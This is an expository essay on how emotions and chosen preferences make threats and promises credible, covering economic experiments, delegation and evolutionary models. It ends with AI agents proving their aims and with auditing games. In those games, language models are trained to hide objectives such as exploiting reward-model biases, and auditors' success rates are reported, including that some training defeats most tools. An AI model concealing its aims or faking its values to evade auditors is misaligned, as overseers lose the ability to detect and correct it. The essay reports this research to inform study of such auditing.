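This only works if people can see each other's feelings, at least roughly. Reed and DeScioli review several experiments that they and their colleagues ran, mostly with small sums of real money, to test whether facial expressions make people more believable.

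The most relevant experiment is a 2014 version of the ultimatum game, which they ran online with Steven Pinker. The players had one dollar to divide. Before making an offer, the proposer read a demand from the responder and watched a short video of her face. She was actually an actress, trained to look either angry or neutral. In some games she demanded 50%, and in others at least 70%.

When the responder demanded 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%. Responders in such games often reject offers below half even when they haven't threatened to, so proposers probably believed the smaller demand anyway. This pattern is good evidence that the anger worked by making a doubtful threat more credible. If proposers had just found an angry woman unpleasant or frightening, they should have offered her more in both cases.

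But the experiment shows only how the audience reacts to anger. The actress did not intend to turn down any offer, so the experiment can't show whether people who look angry carry out their threats. A dollar is also very little to lose, and a scowl might sway a proposer less if he were selling a house.

In an experiment on smiles, participants talked freely before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers filmed the conversations and coded the players' faces muscle by muscle to separate felt smiles, which involve the muscle around the eyes, from contrived ones.

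Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners weren't clearly more likely to cooperate in return. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the partners may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. In some other experiments, people who received more smiles did cooperate more. Contrived smiles also predicted cooperation as well as felt ones did, which is awkward for the theory. If a smile is believable because it is hard to fake, only felt smiles should have predicted cooperation.

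Two more experiments concern claims about facts. In one, a player was told that his partner had lost all her fish in a storm, and he could send her up to 30 of his own, worth a cent each. He sent about 17 if she looked sad in her video and about 11 if she looked neutral. Her expression no longer made a significant difference when the experimenters confirmed the loss, which suggests that he had treated her sadness as evidence of the loss and hadn't simply felt sorry for her.

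In the other experiment, a scout warned the player that warriors were coming from the east. The player knew there was only a 25% chance that the scout was loyal. When the scout's face was neutral, 25% of players believed the warning, and when it was frightened, 39% did. The increase was significant, but most players still thought the frightened scout was lying. A frightened face did not significantly help a merchant who claimed to have no stolen gold in his cart.

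Reed and DeScioli conclude from the merchant's case that a face that shows fear helps an honest scout but exposes a smuggler at the border. Someone with an expressive face has the same problem as the castle's defender who cannot lie.

### How a spoken threat can create the anger behind it

In these experiments people's facial expressions support what they say, but saying it may also produce the emotion. *Credible Threats* starts from the psychological theory that people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and that frustration makes them angry and aggressive. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith had already applied this theory to two-stage games. *Credible Threats* extends their model to longer games, so that it can cover those in which a player first announces a threat.

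A simplified example shows why the announcement could matter. A responder is waiting for her share of $100. For each dollar her share falls short of what she expected, every dollar the proposer keeps bothers her as much as losing half a cent. He offers her $10 and keeps $90.

If she had expected $20, the $10 offer disappoints her by $10. Each of the $90 he would keep then bothers her as much as losing 5 cents, for a total of $4.50. That is less than the $10 she is offered, so she accepts. If she had expected $40, her disappointment is $30, and each of his dollars bothers her as much as losing 15 cents. The total is $13.50, which is more than the offer, so she refuses.

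Her temper is the same in both cases, and only her expectations differ. If announcing "I won't take less than $40" leads her to expect $40, the announcement makes her more dangerous to disappoint. A purely calculating player gains nothing from saying the same words. But she has to believe the threat too. If she demands $70 without expecting to get it, an offer of $50 won't make her any angrier than if she had said nothing.

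The same reasoning gives people a second reason to keep promises. In Frank's account, a person keeps his promise because breaking it would make him feel guilty. Here, he may have no conscience and keep it because breaking it would make the other person furious. The promise has raised her hopes, and dashing them would provoke her to punish him when she would otherwise have thought it not worth the trouble. This works only if she gets a chance to punish him, so Parfit's driver, safe at home behind a locked door, could still cheat the stranger.

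### The trouble with fakes

If looking angry or trustworthy brings better terms, people have a reason to fake these looks. This is probably the most serious objection to the theory, and the experiment with the actress illustrates it, since she scowled on request and proposers offered more.

Frank replies, using signalling theory, that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to fake, people would stop taking notice of them and there would be nothing to gain by faking them. In *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a generally admiring review of the book, Collins (2012) isn't satisfied with this. He accepts that faking involves some difficulty, but it seems small to him, and he points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He wonders whether faking might bring little benefit, but then it is hard to see why we put such faith in emotions. Or perhaps cheats are found out too often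 to prosper, in which case their reputation matters much more than the signal.

The damage this does depends on how many cheats get through. In the partnership model, suppose honest people always pass inspection, but some cheats also pass and deal with honest partners. The table gives average earnings when half the population is honest, and the share of honest people at which the population would eventually settle.

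| Cheats who pass inspection | Honest people earn | Cheats earn | Where the population settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 75% honest |
| 1 in 20 | 28 | 22 | About 73% honest, if it starts above about 16% |
| 1 in 5 | 23 | 27 | Nobody honest |

If only a few cheats pass as honest, the outcome barely changes, except that honesty can no longer spread from a tiny minority. If one cheat in five passes, the share of honest people falls whatever the starting mix. The exact figures depend on the payoffs, so they aren't evidence about real psychopaths. They do suggest that Frank doesn't need emotions to be impossible to fake, but that a fairly modest rate of faking is enough to destroy the mix of honest people and cheats he wants to explain.

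People also seem to trust signals that take almost no effort to produce. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, note that strangers often trust each other in one-off exchanges when they can easily communicate their intentions and feelings. Even people known to have broken someone's trust often win it back with a promise or an apology. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that we believe emotional signals only because they are hard to produce. Perhaps we are too trusting, or most people who apologise mean it. Leaders have tried to exploit the same readiness to believe, as with Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", quoted in *Emotions*, a chapter on behavioural economics.

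### Could it all be reputation?

A simpler explanation for honest behaviour is that cheating damages a person's reputation. Collins thinks Frank gives too little weight to this kind of calculation. He cites experimental evidence that people adjust their behaviour to the rewards and the chance of being caught. He adds that people with higher IQs are more trustworthy, though he doubts they are more emotional.

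Frank's answer, as Collins reports it, is that people are too impatient to protect their reputations by calculation alone. Suppose cheating a customer would bring a trader 60 today and cost him 100 in lost business next year. If he values next year's money at half of today's, the loss feels like 50 and he cheats. If cheating would also make him feel guilty straight away, and the guilt is as bad as losing 15, the total loss feels like 65 and he stays honest. Evolution might have produced a more patient trader, but it tends to modify existing traits, and impatience may have been useful in other ways.

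This reply is plausible, but if it's right, the trader's guilt helps him even if nobody can see it. The guilt corrects his short-sightedness, and his customers need only look at his record. So the fact that people feel guilt isn't by itself evidence that guilt evolved as a visible commitment. The same may be true of anger, which could help an impatient person build a reputation for retaliating.

Having strangers play only once means they have no future business to lose, but it can't completely exclude the effects of reputation. If guilt evolved among people who kept meeting each other, players may still feel it after an experimenter explains that the game is anonymous, just as people still feel disgust at a cockroach they have been told is sterile. The experiments on anger and sadness are harder to explain this way, because a change in a stranger's face altered what players did even though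 they had no record to go on. There is therefore quite good evidence that people respond to emotional signals, but the claim that anger and guilt exist because of those responses is much more speculative.

### Why an emotion made to order is less convincing

Even if Frank and Hirshleifer are right about evolution, it doesn't follow that someone who lacks a temper would benefit from acquiring one. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so a feeling could spread while making the people who have it miserable. A man born hot-tempered also has no earlier, calmer self whose values we could use to judge his temper, whereas an agent that deliberately changes itself has to be better off by the values it had before the change.

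People also usually can't choose to feel an emotion just because it would be useful, at least not directly. Elster (1998) raises this question in *Emotions and Economic Theory*. The prospect of a better price is a reason to want to be angry, but it isn't something to be angry about. Similarly, the million dollars in the toxin puzzle is a reason to want to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. A machine that could edit its own preferences would not have this problem.

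A deliberately frozen value would be harder for others to believe in than anger, because part of what makes an angry man believable is that he didn't choose to be angry. He has probably been like this for years, with waiters and with his own children, often when it did him no good. Those outbursts are evidence that he can't help it, since he would have avoided them if he could. A negotiator who acquired a loathing of low offers just before the negotiations has no such history. She could build one by acquiring the loathing early and letting it ruin some smaller bargains first, but she would lose what she could have gained from them.

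The ultimatum game shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10 of every 100 responders are hot-tempered by nature and would refuse anything under $40, and that only 2 of the other 90 can fake anger convincingly. If a proposer sees an angry responder, the chance that her anger is real is 10 in 12, or 83%. Offering $40 is worthwhile once that chance is above about 39%, so he offers it. Now suppose that all 100 can look equally angry whenever they like. They all have a reason to do so, so he learns nothing from seeing an angry face, and the chance that the anger is real is only 10%. He therefore offers everyone $1, and the ten hot-tempered responders refuse it.

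Someone who has really changed her own preferences is in the same position as those ten. Her rival can't tell from her face whether she has changed them, so she has to give him some other way to check.

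## When chosen or selected preferences beat self-interest

Even a rival who can check someone's preferences will give way only if it is worth his while. The ultimatum game suits a stubborn responder, because the proposer makes only one offer and gets nothing if she refuses it. Economists use two families of models to work out how often a changed preference helps in less convenient situations. In models of *strategic delegation*, a principal, such as the owner of a firm, appoints a delegate and decides what he will care about. In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, people act on whatever preferences they have, and the preferences that bring in more money, food or children become more common without anyone choosing them.

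In both families, what an agent tries to achieve can differ from what counts as success. The owner judges her delegate by her own profit, which corresponds to her original values. Evolution has no values, so the measure of success there is material payoff, whether or not anyone wants it.

### A manager who sells too much

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that an owner who cares only about profit and has a competitor often shouldn't hire a manager who cares only about profit.

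Two hypothetical firms bottle the same mineral water at no cost. Each decides how much to sell without seeing the other's decision, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total they sell. If firm B sells 4 units, firm A's profit from selling *x* units is *x*(8 − *x*) dollars, which is highest when *x* is 4. The same is true for firm B if firm A sells 4. When both managers care only about profit, each therefore sells 4 units, the price is $4 and each firm earns $16.

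Now A's owner offers her manager a cent for every dollar of profit and three cents for every unit he sells, and lowers his salary so that he costs her no more than before. He will behave as if each unit brought in $3 more than its price. If he expects B to sell *y*, he sells (15 − *y*)/2. B's manager has read the contract and expects A to sell more. He still wants only profit, so he sells (12 − *x*)/2 when he expects A to sell *x*. Both managers' expectations are correct only when A sells 6 and B sells 3.

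| | A sells | B sells | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 4 | 4 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| A's manager gets a bonus of 3 | 6 | 3 | $3 | $18 | $9 |
| Each manager gets a bonus of 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | $2.40 | $11.52 | $11.52 |

A's owner is $2 richer because she hired someone who doesn't share her aims. A bonus of 3 is her best choice while B has none. A bonus of 6 would take her back to $16, and anything higher would leave her worse off than no bonus.

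B's owner can offer a bonus too. Each owner's best bonus is 3 minus a quarter of the other's, so when both choose their best bonus given the other's, both choose 2.4. They then earn $11.52 each, far less than they earned without bonuses. But an owner who dropped her bonus while the other kept his would earn only $10.24.

The contract has to bind A's owner too. Once B has settled on 3 units, A's owner would earn $20.25 by selling 4.5 units but only $18 by selling 6, so she would like to tell her manager privately to ignore the bonus. If B's manager suspects this, he will expect A to sell 4.5 units and will sell 3.75 instead of 3. A will then do better by selling slightly less than 4.5, and further adjustments of this kind bring both firms back to 4.

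*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tests delegation in the laboratory using the ultimatum game. Proposers did better when they bargained through a delegate whose contract the responder could see. This supports the general claim that a go-between can improve one's terms, but perhaps for a different reason. Refusing a delegate's low offer may also cost him his pay, and the responder may not want to punish him for his employer's greed. B's manager has no such concern when he cuts his output.

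### Why some distortion nearly always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that the mineral-water firms are not a special case. Their theorem covers games in which players choose an amount of something, such as output or effort, and any kind of distortion that can vary in degree, whether positive or negative. One example is concern for the other player's payoff, which is altruism when positive and spite when negative. For almost every combination of game and distortion, some nonzero degree of distortion gives a player a higher true payoff than plain self-interest does, if the rival is self-interested and can see the distortion.

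The proof compares two effects. Let *x* be the player's action and *y* the rival's. Let π₁ and π₂ be the rates at which the player's true payoff rises with *x* and with *y*, and let *x*′ and *y*′ be the rates at which a slight distortion changes the two actions. The distortion then changes the player's true payoff at the rate

π₁*x*′ + π₂*y*′.

A self-interested player has already chosen the best *x*, so a small step in either direction barely lowers his payoff, just as a small step from the top of a rounded hill barely lowers you. This makes π₁ zero, and the first term disappears. The second term is the effect of the rival's reaction. The rival chose *y* to maximize his own payoff, so π₂ need not be zero.

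With a bonus of only 0.15, A loses much less by overselling than it gains from B's reaction. A sells 4.1 units and B cuts back to 3.95. If B had stayed at 4, A would have earned $15.99, one cent less than without the bonus. B's cut adds 20.5 cents, so A earns about $16.20. As the bonus grows, the cost of overselling rises relative to the gain from B's reaction. With a bonus of 3, overselling costs A's owner $4 and B's reaction brings her $6.

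The theorem guarantees only that some distortion helps, and a distortion in the wrong direction does harm. If A's owner *fined* her manager 0.15 per unit, he would sell 3.9 units, B would sell 4.05, and she would earn about $15.80. "Almost every" is also a technical term, meaning that exceptions exist but are so rare that a random adjustment to the payoffs would almost certainly remove them.

The theorem doesn't cover some important games because their choices don't come in degrees. In Chicken, a driver either swerves or doesn't. A raider's victim likewise either retaliates or doesn't, and a taste for revenge changes nothing unless it outweighs what the victim would lose by retaliating. Changing one's values can still help in such games, but a small change may be useless.

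Pure conflict is another exception. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) shows that a player who commits to treating some different payoffs as equally good gains nothing in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If her commitment helped her, her rival would lose by reacting to it and would do better to act as if she had never made it. Strategic freezing therefore works only if the rival can gain by accommodating the freezer, for example by avoiding a crash or closing a sale.

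### Tough tastes and soft ones

A's owner wanted an aggressive manager because her rival backs off when faced with aggression. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when one side doing more makes the other want to do less, and *strategic complements* when it makes the other want to do more. Demands in bargaining over a fixed sum are substitutes. If one side is certain to insist on $80 of the $100, the other does best to ask for $20.

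Prices are usually complements. Suppose two cafés have no costs, and each sells 12 cups, minus its own price in dollars, plus half the other's price. Self-interested owners both charge $8 and earn $64. Now one owner hires a manager who is proud of high prices and acts as if each dollar on the price were worth an extra $1.50 to him. He charges $8.80, and the other café raises its price to $8.20. The first owner's profit rises to $64.24, but her rival's rises more, to $67.24. If each owner hires a manager whose pride maximizes her own profit, given the other's choice, each earns about $66.60.

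Fershtman and Judd found the same contrast. Owners whose firms compete over quantities reward their managers for sales, while owners whose firms compete over prices make their managers less eager to sell. A preference that is useful against one rival may therefore be harmful against another, which is a reason not to freeze it.

In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), which departure from self-interest is useful depends on how the rival reacts and whether the rival's action helps or hurts. B's extra output hurts A, and A's aggression makes B produce less. A café gains when its competitor charges more, and its own high price encourages the competitor to do so. In an arms race, a neighbour's weapons hurt a state, but building more makes the neighbour build more too, so the state would gain from a visible distaste for weapons.

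### Tastes that spread because they pay

Güth and Yaari (1992) introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection acts on preferences rather than directly on conduct. Parents might pass successful preferences on to their children, or people might imitate whoever is doing well.

Heifetz and colleagues apply this to a game like the one between the mineral-water firms. Each player has a mistaken belief about how profitable the market is instead of a bonus. An optimist who thinks the 12 in the price rule is really 15 behaves exactly like a manager with a bonus of 3. If players can see each other's biases and the more successful types multiply, the whole population ends up with the same bias, and the realists die out.

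For goods that are partial substitutes, this bias is *b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²), where α is the price at which nobody would buy and *b* measures how much one seller's output lowers the other's price. With α = 12, the bias approaches 2.4, the figure the two owners chose, as the products become identical. It is zero only when *b* is zero, meaning the sellers don't affect each other. Natural selection can thus lead to a population in which everyone earns $11.52, although everyone would earn $16 if all were realists. A lone realist among the optimists earns only $10.24, so realists cannot spread again.

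*The Evolutionary Role of Toughness in Bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) studies toughness among bargainers who don't know how much the other side values the goods. An example shows the appeal of toughness and its drawback. A seller has a painting that is worthless to him. He knows only that the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and he names one price.

An ordinary buyer accepts any price below what the painting is worth to her. The seller asks for $50, she buys half the time, and her average gain, counting the times when she buys nothing, is $12.50. A tougher buyer refuses any deal that leaves her less than $20 better off. If the seller knows this, he asks for $40. She buys only when she values the painting at $60 or more, but her average gain rises to $16. The seller's average income falls from $25 to $16, so he loses $9 while she gains only $3.50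 from being tougher.

Moderate toughness is best for the buyer. Her average gain peaks at about $16.70 when she insists on being $33 better off. If she insists on more than about $67, she misses so many purchases that she would do better as an ordinary buyer. If the seller can't see that she is tough, he still asks for $50, and a buyer who insists on being $20 better off then gains an average of only $10.50, less than if she had no such taste.

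A taste can spread even when no one can tell which people have it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, argued that a taste for rejecting unfair offers can survive in small groups even when bargaining is anonymous.

Suppose six people each play the ultimatum game with all the others, once as proposer and once as responder. They can offer either $1 or $40 out of $100. One of the six hates unfair offers and refuses $1. The others know that he exists but not who he is. Each has only a one-in-five chance of facing him, well below the 39% that would make $40 worth offering, so they all offer $1. He loses $5 by refusing five offers. But each of the others loses $99 when proposing to him, a loss he avoids because he never plays against himself. He earns $495 in total and they earn $401 each.

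Selection favors whoever earns more than the rest, so his taste spreads. When a second person acquires it, an ordinary member of the group has a 40% chance of facing a refuser and starts to offer $40. The two refusers now earn $556 each and the others $422. But in a group of more than 100, a lone refuser loses his dollar so often that he earns less than the others.

This result doesn't fully carry over to someone who is choosing her own preferences. The first refuser would have earned $500 if he had accepted everything, so he made himself $5 worse off financially. Evolution can favour a taste that is bad for the person who has it, as long as it is worse for his competitors. The second refuser does gain financially, because she earns $556 instead of $401.

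### Why other models select cooperation

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about competition. They allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of a game and matched players at random. When players can see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can last, meaning one that gives a pair of similar players the most they could both get.

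The mineral-water game shows why an inefficient outcome is unstable. Suppose everyone is an optimist who sells 4.8 and earns $11.52. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, and so are willing to take any action. When they meet an optimist, they can also sell 4.8 and earn $11.52. When they meet each other, they can sell 3 each and earn $18. They therefore earn more on average than the optimists, and multiply.

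Optimism won in the earlier model partly because the only alternatives were more optimism, less optimism and pessimism. None of these lets a player be generous to some people and aggressive towards others. So when a model predicts tough preferences, one should ask which other preferences it allowed.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, add the option of leaving one partner for another. In one of their examples, two partners who take different roles earn 8 and 2. A selfish person prefers the better role whatever the other does, so two selfish partners both insist on it and earn 3 each. Someone who cares only about the pair's total is happy with 8 and 2, even if they always get the 2. They could leave a partner who always takes the 8 but have no wish to, so they remain open to exploitation.

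Two kinds of preference avoid both problems in all the games that Wang and Wu consider, provided people can see each other's types:

- A *morally constrained selfish* person wants as much as possible for herself, but gets no satisfaction from it unless the pair's total is as large as it could be. She will share the roles by tossing a coin, which gives her 5 on average, and will look for another partner if she keeps getting 2.
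- A *parochial efficient* person cares about the pair's total, but only when her partner is of her own kind. She doesn't mind getting 2 because the 8 goes to someone like her, and her kind averages 5.

When types are hidden, only the parochial preference is sure to keep its advantage. A morally constrained woman who is unhappy with her partner may stay with him because someone new could turn out to be of another type and not keep to the fair arrangement she suggests. A parochial woman gets no satisfaction from a partner of another type however he behaves, so she has nothing to fear from trying someone new. As a result, people in the model sort themselves into recognisable groups, whereas Frank's model assumed that honest partners could detect each other at a cost.

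These results are less encouraging for a pair of rivals than for a population. The newcomers who displace the optimists need other newcomers to meet, and the unhappy partners need someone else to go to. Two states that share a border, or a buyer and the only seller of a particular house, have neither. They are more like the two firms, where toughness was an advantage.

Cooperation is nonetheless possible between just two players if they choose the right preferences. Halpern and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both players treat any payoff of 10 or more as equally good. Neither then sees 11 as better than 10, so they can cooperate. Each still prefers 1 to 0, and so will defect against a defector. A player who switched to preferring 11 over 10 would therefore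 provoke defection and get no more than 10.

Halpern and colleagues find that in games where actions are strategic substitutes, such a commitment works like a threat if only one player makes it and like a favourable promise if both do. The two bottlers with bonuses of 2.4 instead treated each other worse than self-interest required. Their owners could only encourage or discourage sales, and could not make a manager content with a fair profit.

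### When the rival sees less

All these advantages depend on the rival's reaction, and he can react only to what he sees. Suppose that, among a large number of ordinary mineral-water firms, one has a bonus that its rival sees only some of the time. A rival who doesn't see it assumes he is facing an ordinary firm and sells 4. The table shows the average profit of the firm with the bonus if its manager always knows whether the rival has seen the bonus.

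| Chance that the rival sees the bonus | Best bonus | Profit with the best bonus | Profit with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 75% | 2.18 | $17.09 | $16.94 |
| 50% | 1.41 | $16.47 | $15.88 |
| 25% | 0.69 | $16.11 | $14.81 |
| 0% | 0 | $16.00 | $13.75 |

The gain falls faster than the chance that the rival sees the bonus. Halving that chance removes about three-quarters of the extra $2, even if the owner reduces the bonus to suit. If she can't change a bonus of 3, she gains only if the rival sees it more than about 53% of the time. A frozen value is like the fixed bonus in the last column, because its holder can't weaken it when rivals are less likely to see it.

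When people can't observe each other's preferences, any outcome that lasts must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, according to Dekel and colleagues' theorem. This favours self-interested conduct. If other people would act the same way whatever I wanted, a taste that makes me give up money can't earn any of it back. Other preferences could survive only if they led to the same conduct as self-interest or never made a difference.

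When the chance of observing preferences is just above zero, the result depends on how players observe them. Dekel and colleagues found that even a tiny chance of seeing the other player's preferences perfectly can undermine an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose ordinary firms sell 4 each, and some newcomers do the same except when they recognise one another, in which case they sell 3. If this happens in one meeting in a hundred, they gain $2 in that meeting and lose nothing in the other ninety-nine. By contrast, a firm with a tough preference loses money whenever its rival fails to notice that preference.

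Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that signals don't have this effect if each one reveals almost nothing about the other player's preferences. Every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any change of action would make a player worse off) then remains stable, however often the signals arrive, so rare but certain proof of a player's preferences can matter more than frequent weak hints. In the bottlers' game, a newcomer who mistakenly sells 3 to an ordinary firm earns $15 instead of $16. She gains from acting on a hint only if it is right more than a third of the time, and when newcomers are rare, a weak hint will usually be wrong.

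The advantage can survive moderate uncertainty about the other player's preferences. In Heifetz and colleagues' example with noisy observation, each player sees the other's bias plus a random error, and selection still doesn't lead to a population of unbiased players. But the error has a maximum size, so a strong enough bias can't be mistaken for no bias. They could not extend their general theorem to noisy observation, because such games usually have many equilibria and it is unclear which one a small distortion would lead to. Halpern and colleagues similarly find that their results hold if players are sufficiently likely to see each other's commitments, but only Nash equilibria remain when this chance is close to zero.

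A rival who can't see an agent's aims may still adapt to them if the two meet repeatedly. Suppose B's manager knows nothing about A's bonus of 3 and starts by selling 4. A's manager sells 5.5, and A's firm earns only $13.75. Next season B's manager expects another 5.5 and cuts his output to 3.25. If each keeps responding to the other's last move, they approach 6 and 3, just as if B had read the contract, but A's owner gets this result only after a bad first season.

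McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated a longer process of this kind. In each game, two players repeatedly chose whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gained 2. After each repeated game, they could try a small change in strategy, and a selfish learner kept any change that raised her own payoff. When two selfish learners met, only about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended with both refusing to help.

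The alternative learner tried to raise the pair's combined earnings when the two were earning similar amounts, and to narrow the gap when they weren't. When it was paired with a selfish learner, most runs ended in cooperation. The selfish learner did not have to know its partner's objective. It found by trial and error that cooperating earned it more, because its partner cooperated conditionally.

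McAvoy and colleagues then let objectives evolve too. Selfish learners regularly lost ground to fair-minded ones when objectives changed much more slowly than strategies, but selfish learners prevailed when the two changed at a similar pace. A selfish partner needs time to learn that cooperation is worthwhile, and a fair-minded player who changes her objectives before then misses the benefit.

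## Making a change of values visible and permanent

In these models, the modeller chooses how accurately a rival sees an agent's preferences. In practice, both sides would try to change that accuracy. An agent that wants its values to look frozen has a reason to pretend, and a rival who knows this has a reason to distrust what he sees. Even if he believes the agent holds a value today, he still has to judge whether it will hold that value next month.

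### What pretending saves

An agent that really changes its values will sometimes act in ways that its original values condemn, so Miller and colleagues think a successful fake would serve it better. How much better depends on how far the real change would have set back its original values.

Parfit's stranded driver must pay $200 whenever his scruple gets him home. If he could fake the scruple, he would keep the money. If the lift is worth $1,000 to him, he should prefer faking it unless the stranger has more than a 20% chance of detecting this.

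An agent loses much less by having a taste for revenge, because it acts on that taste only when deterrence fails. Suppose the taste deters nine raids in ten. When a raid does happen, an agent with the real taste loses 40 and a pretender loses 30, so a pretender who is believed saves 1 on average. But a raider who sees through the pretence will certainly attack, and the pretender will lose 30. This makes pretending the worse choice if the chance of exposure is above about 4%. So a rival has more reason to doubt a promise than a threat, provided the threat usually works.

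Suspicion also harms sincere agents. For example, the hot-tempered responders got offers of $1 once everyone could look angry at will. An agent that has frozen a value needs to show evidence that a pretender can't copy.

### Paying for belief

Suppose a responder burns some of her own money in front of the proposer before he makes his offer, to show that she is serious. If he believes her, he offers $40. If he doesn't, he offers $1, which a pretender will accept. A pretender would therefore burn up to $39 to be believed, so a sincere responder has to burn more than that to distinguish herself. That leaves her with less than the $1 she could have had without changing her values.

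The same problem affects any signal that makes a pretender lose as much as a sincere agent loses by her original values. For example, an agent might build a record of walking away from mean offers. If she loathes those offers, she doesn't mind refusing them, but by her original values she loses exactly as much as a pretender who refuses them for show. Evidence is useful only if an agent that has changed can produce it with little loss, while one that hasn't would lose a lot by producing it or couldn't produce it at all.

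### When deception evolves too

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) modeled how people's preferences and their skill at hiding them evolve together. Each person in the model has a preference and a level of cunning. The lowest level takes no resources and each higher level takes more, perhaps because a larger brain uses more energy or because learning to deceive leaves less time for learning other things.

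When one person is more cunning than the other, she has some chance of deceiving him. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences, hides her own and makes him expect whatever she likes. He then does what is best for him given that false expectation. If she fails, or if the two are equally cunning, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

Two quantities decide whether cooperation survives. The *deviation gain* is the most that anyone can gain by departing from what everybody else does. The *effective cost of deception* is the cost of a level of cunning divided by the chance that it fools someone at the lowest level, for whichever level makes this ratio smallest:

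*c* = min *k*ₙ / *q*(*n*, 1), taken over levels *n* ≥ 2.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 11 while the other player gets 0. A player therefore gains 1 by deviating from mutual cooperation. Suppose also that there is only one higher level of cunning, which reduces a player's payoff by 0.6.

- If it fools honest people half the time, the effective cost of deception is 1.2. A deceiver gains 0.5 on average and pays 0.6, so deceivers die out.
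- If it fools them 80% of the time, the effective cost is 0.75. A deceiver gains 0.8 and pays 0.6, so deceivers spread.

Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games where players have some way to punish each other, stability depends on whether the deviation gain exceeds the effective cost of deception. If it doesn't, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable, and nobody develops skill at deception. If it does, no outcome is stable. They conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when deceivers of varying skill coexist and get low payoffs.

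Their other results are less comforting. In rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players of different levels can coexist, and the payoff they give up to be cunning cancels what cunning wins them. In one example, nearly everyone gives up 1 unit of payoff to be cunning and ends up almost as badly off as if they had lost every game. In Hawk-Dove, a game much like Chicken, types who cooperate only with their own kind can coexist while the more cunning ones exploit the rest.

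Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also requires honest people to see each other's values perfectly. If they sometimes make mistakes, cooperation is unstable, however much deceivers lose by deceiving. Such mistakes do not destabilize an efficient outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium of the material game.

The model assumes that victims of deception will believe anything and never learn from experience. Heller and Mohlin expect weaker deception to bring a smaller advantage. But the model's central comparison probably applies to bargaining too. Evidence is good enough only if forging it costs more than a forger can expect to win, so evidence that convinces a rival in a dispute over $100 may be worthless in a dispute over a province.

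### Showing the code

A machine could offer evidence that people can't. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might show others its code, or rewrite the code to make its utility function easier to read. Machines that don't want to reveal everything could agree to submit their code to a program that reports their utility functions and nothing else.

A bargainer would have good reason to want that restriction. An agent that reveals its whole mind to prove that it will refuse less than $80 also reveals anything else its rival could exploit, such as which blackmail demands its aversion doesn't cover. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with each other across organisations, recommends a similar tool for ordinary commerce, which would let an agent certify that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance.

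Proofs about conduct can be even stronger. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent booking a trip must attach a proof to every action, showing for instance that its spending stays within 2,000 and that each hotel has a rating of at least 7. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard. However, the proof shows only that the action is within the contract, so an agent whose values opposed the contract could supply the same proof.

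Proving what an agent wants is harder with today's language models because their code doesn't specify a utility function. Developers shape a model's tendencies by training, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can read the model's aims directly from those numbers.

A machine's conduct would also reveal some of its aims. Miller and colleagues point out that it would have to act against its own interests from time to time to hide them. But if a machine can change its values, its past conduct is a poorer guide to its current aims. Others would have to work out which changes it had a strategic reason to make.

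### How well auditors recover an AI model's aims

Researchers test their methods in *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and not to admit it, and another group tries to find the aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the automatic grader that scores a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the trained model found its hidden aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

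Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test from 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each version and could make ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another AI write many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

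Success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51% for the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and was then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A tool meant to make models more honest did worse than conversation alone, partly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

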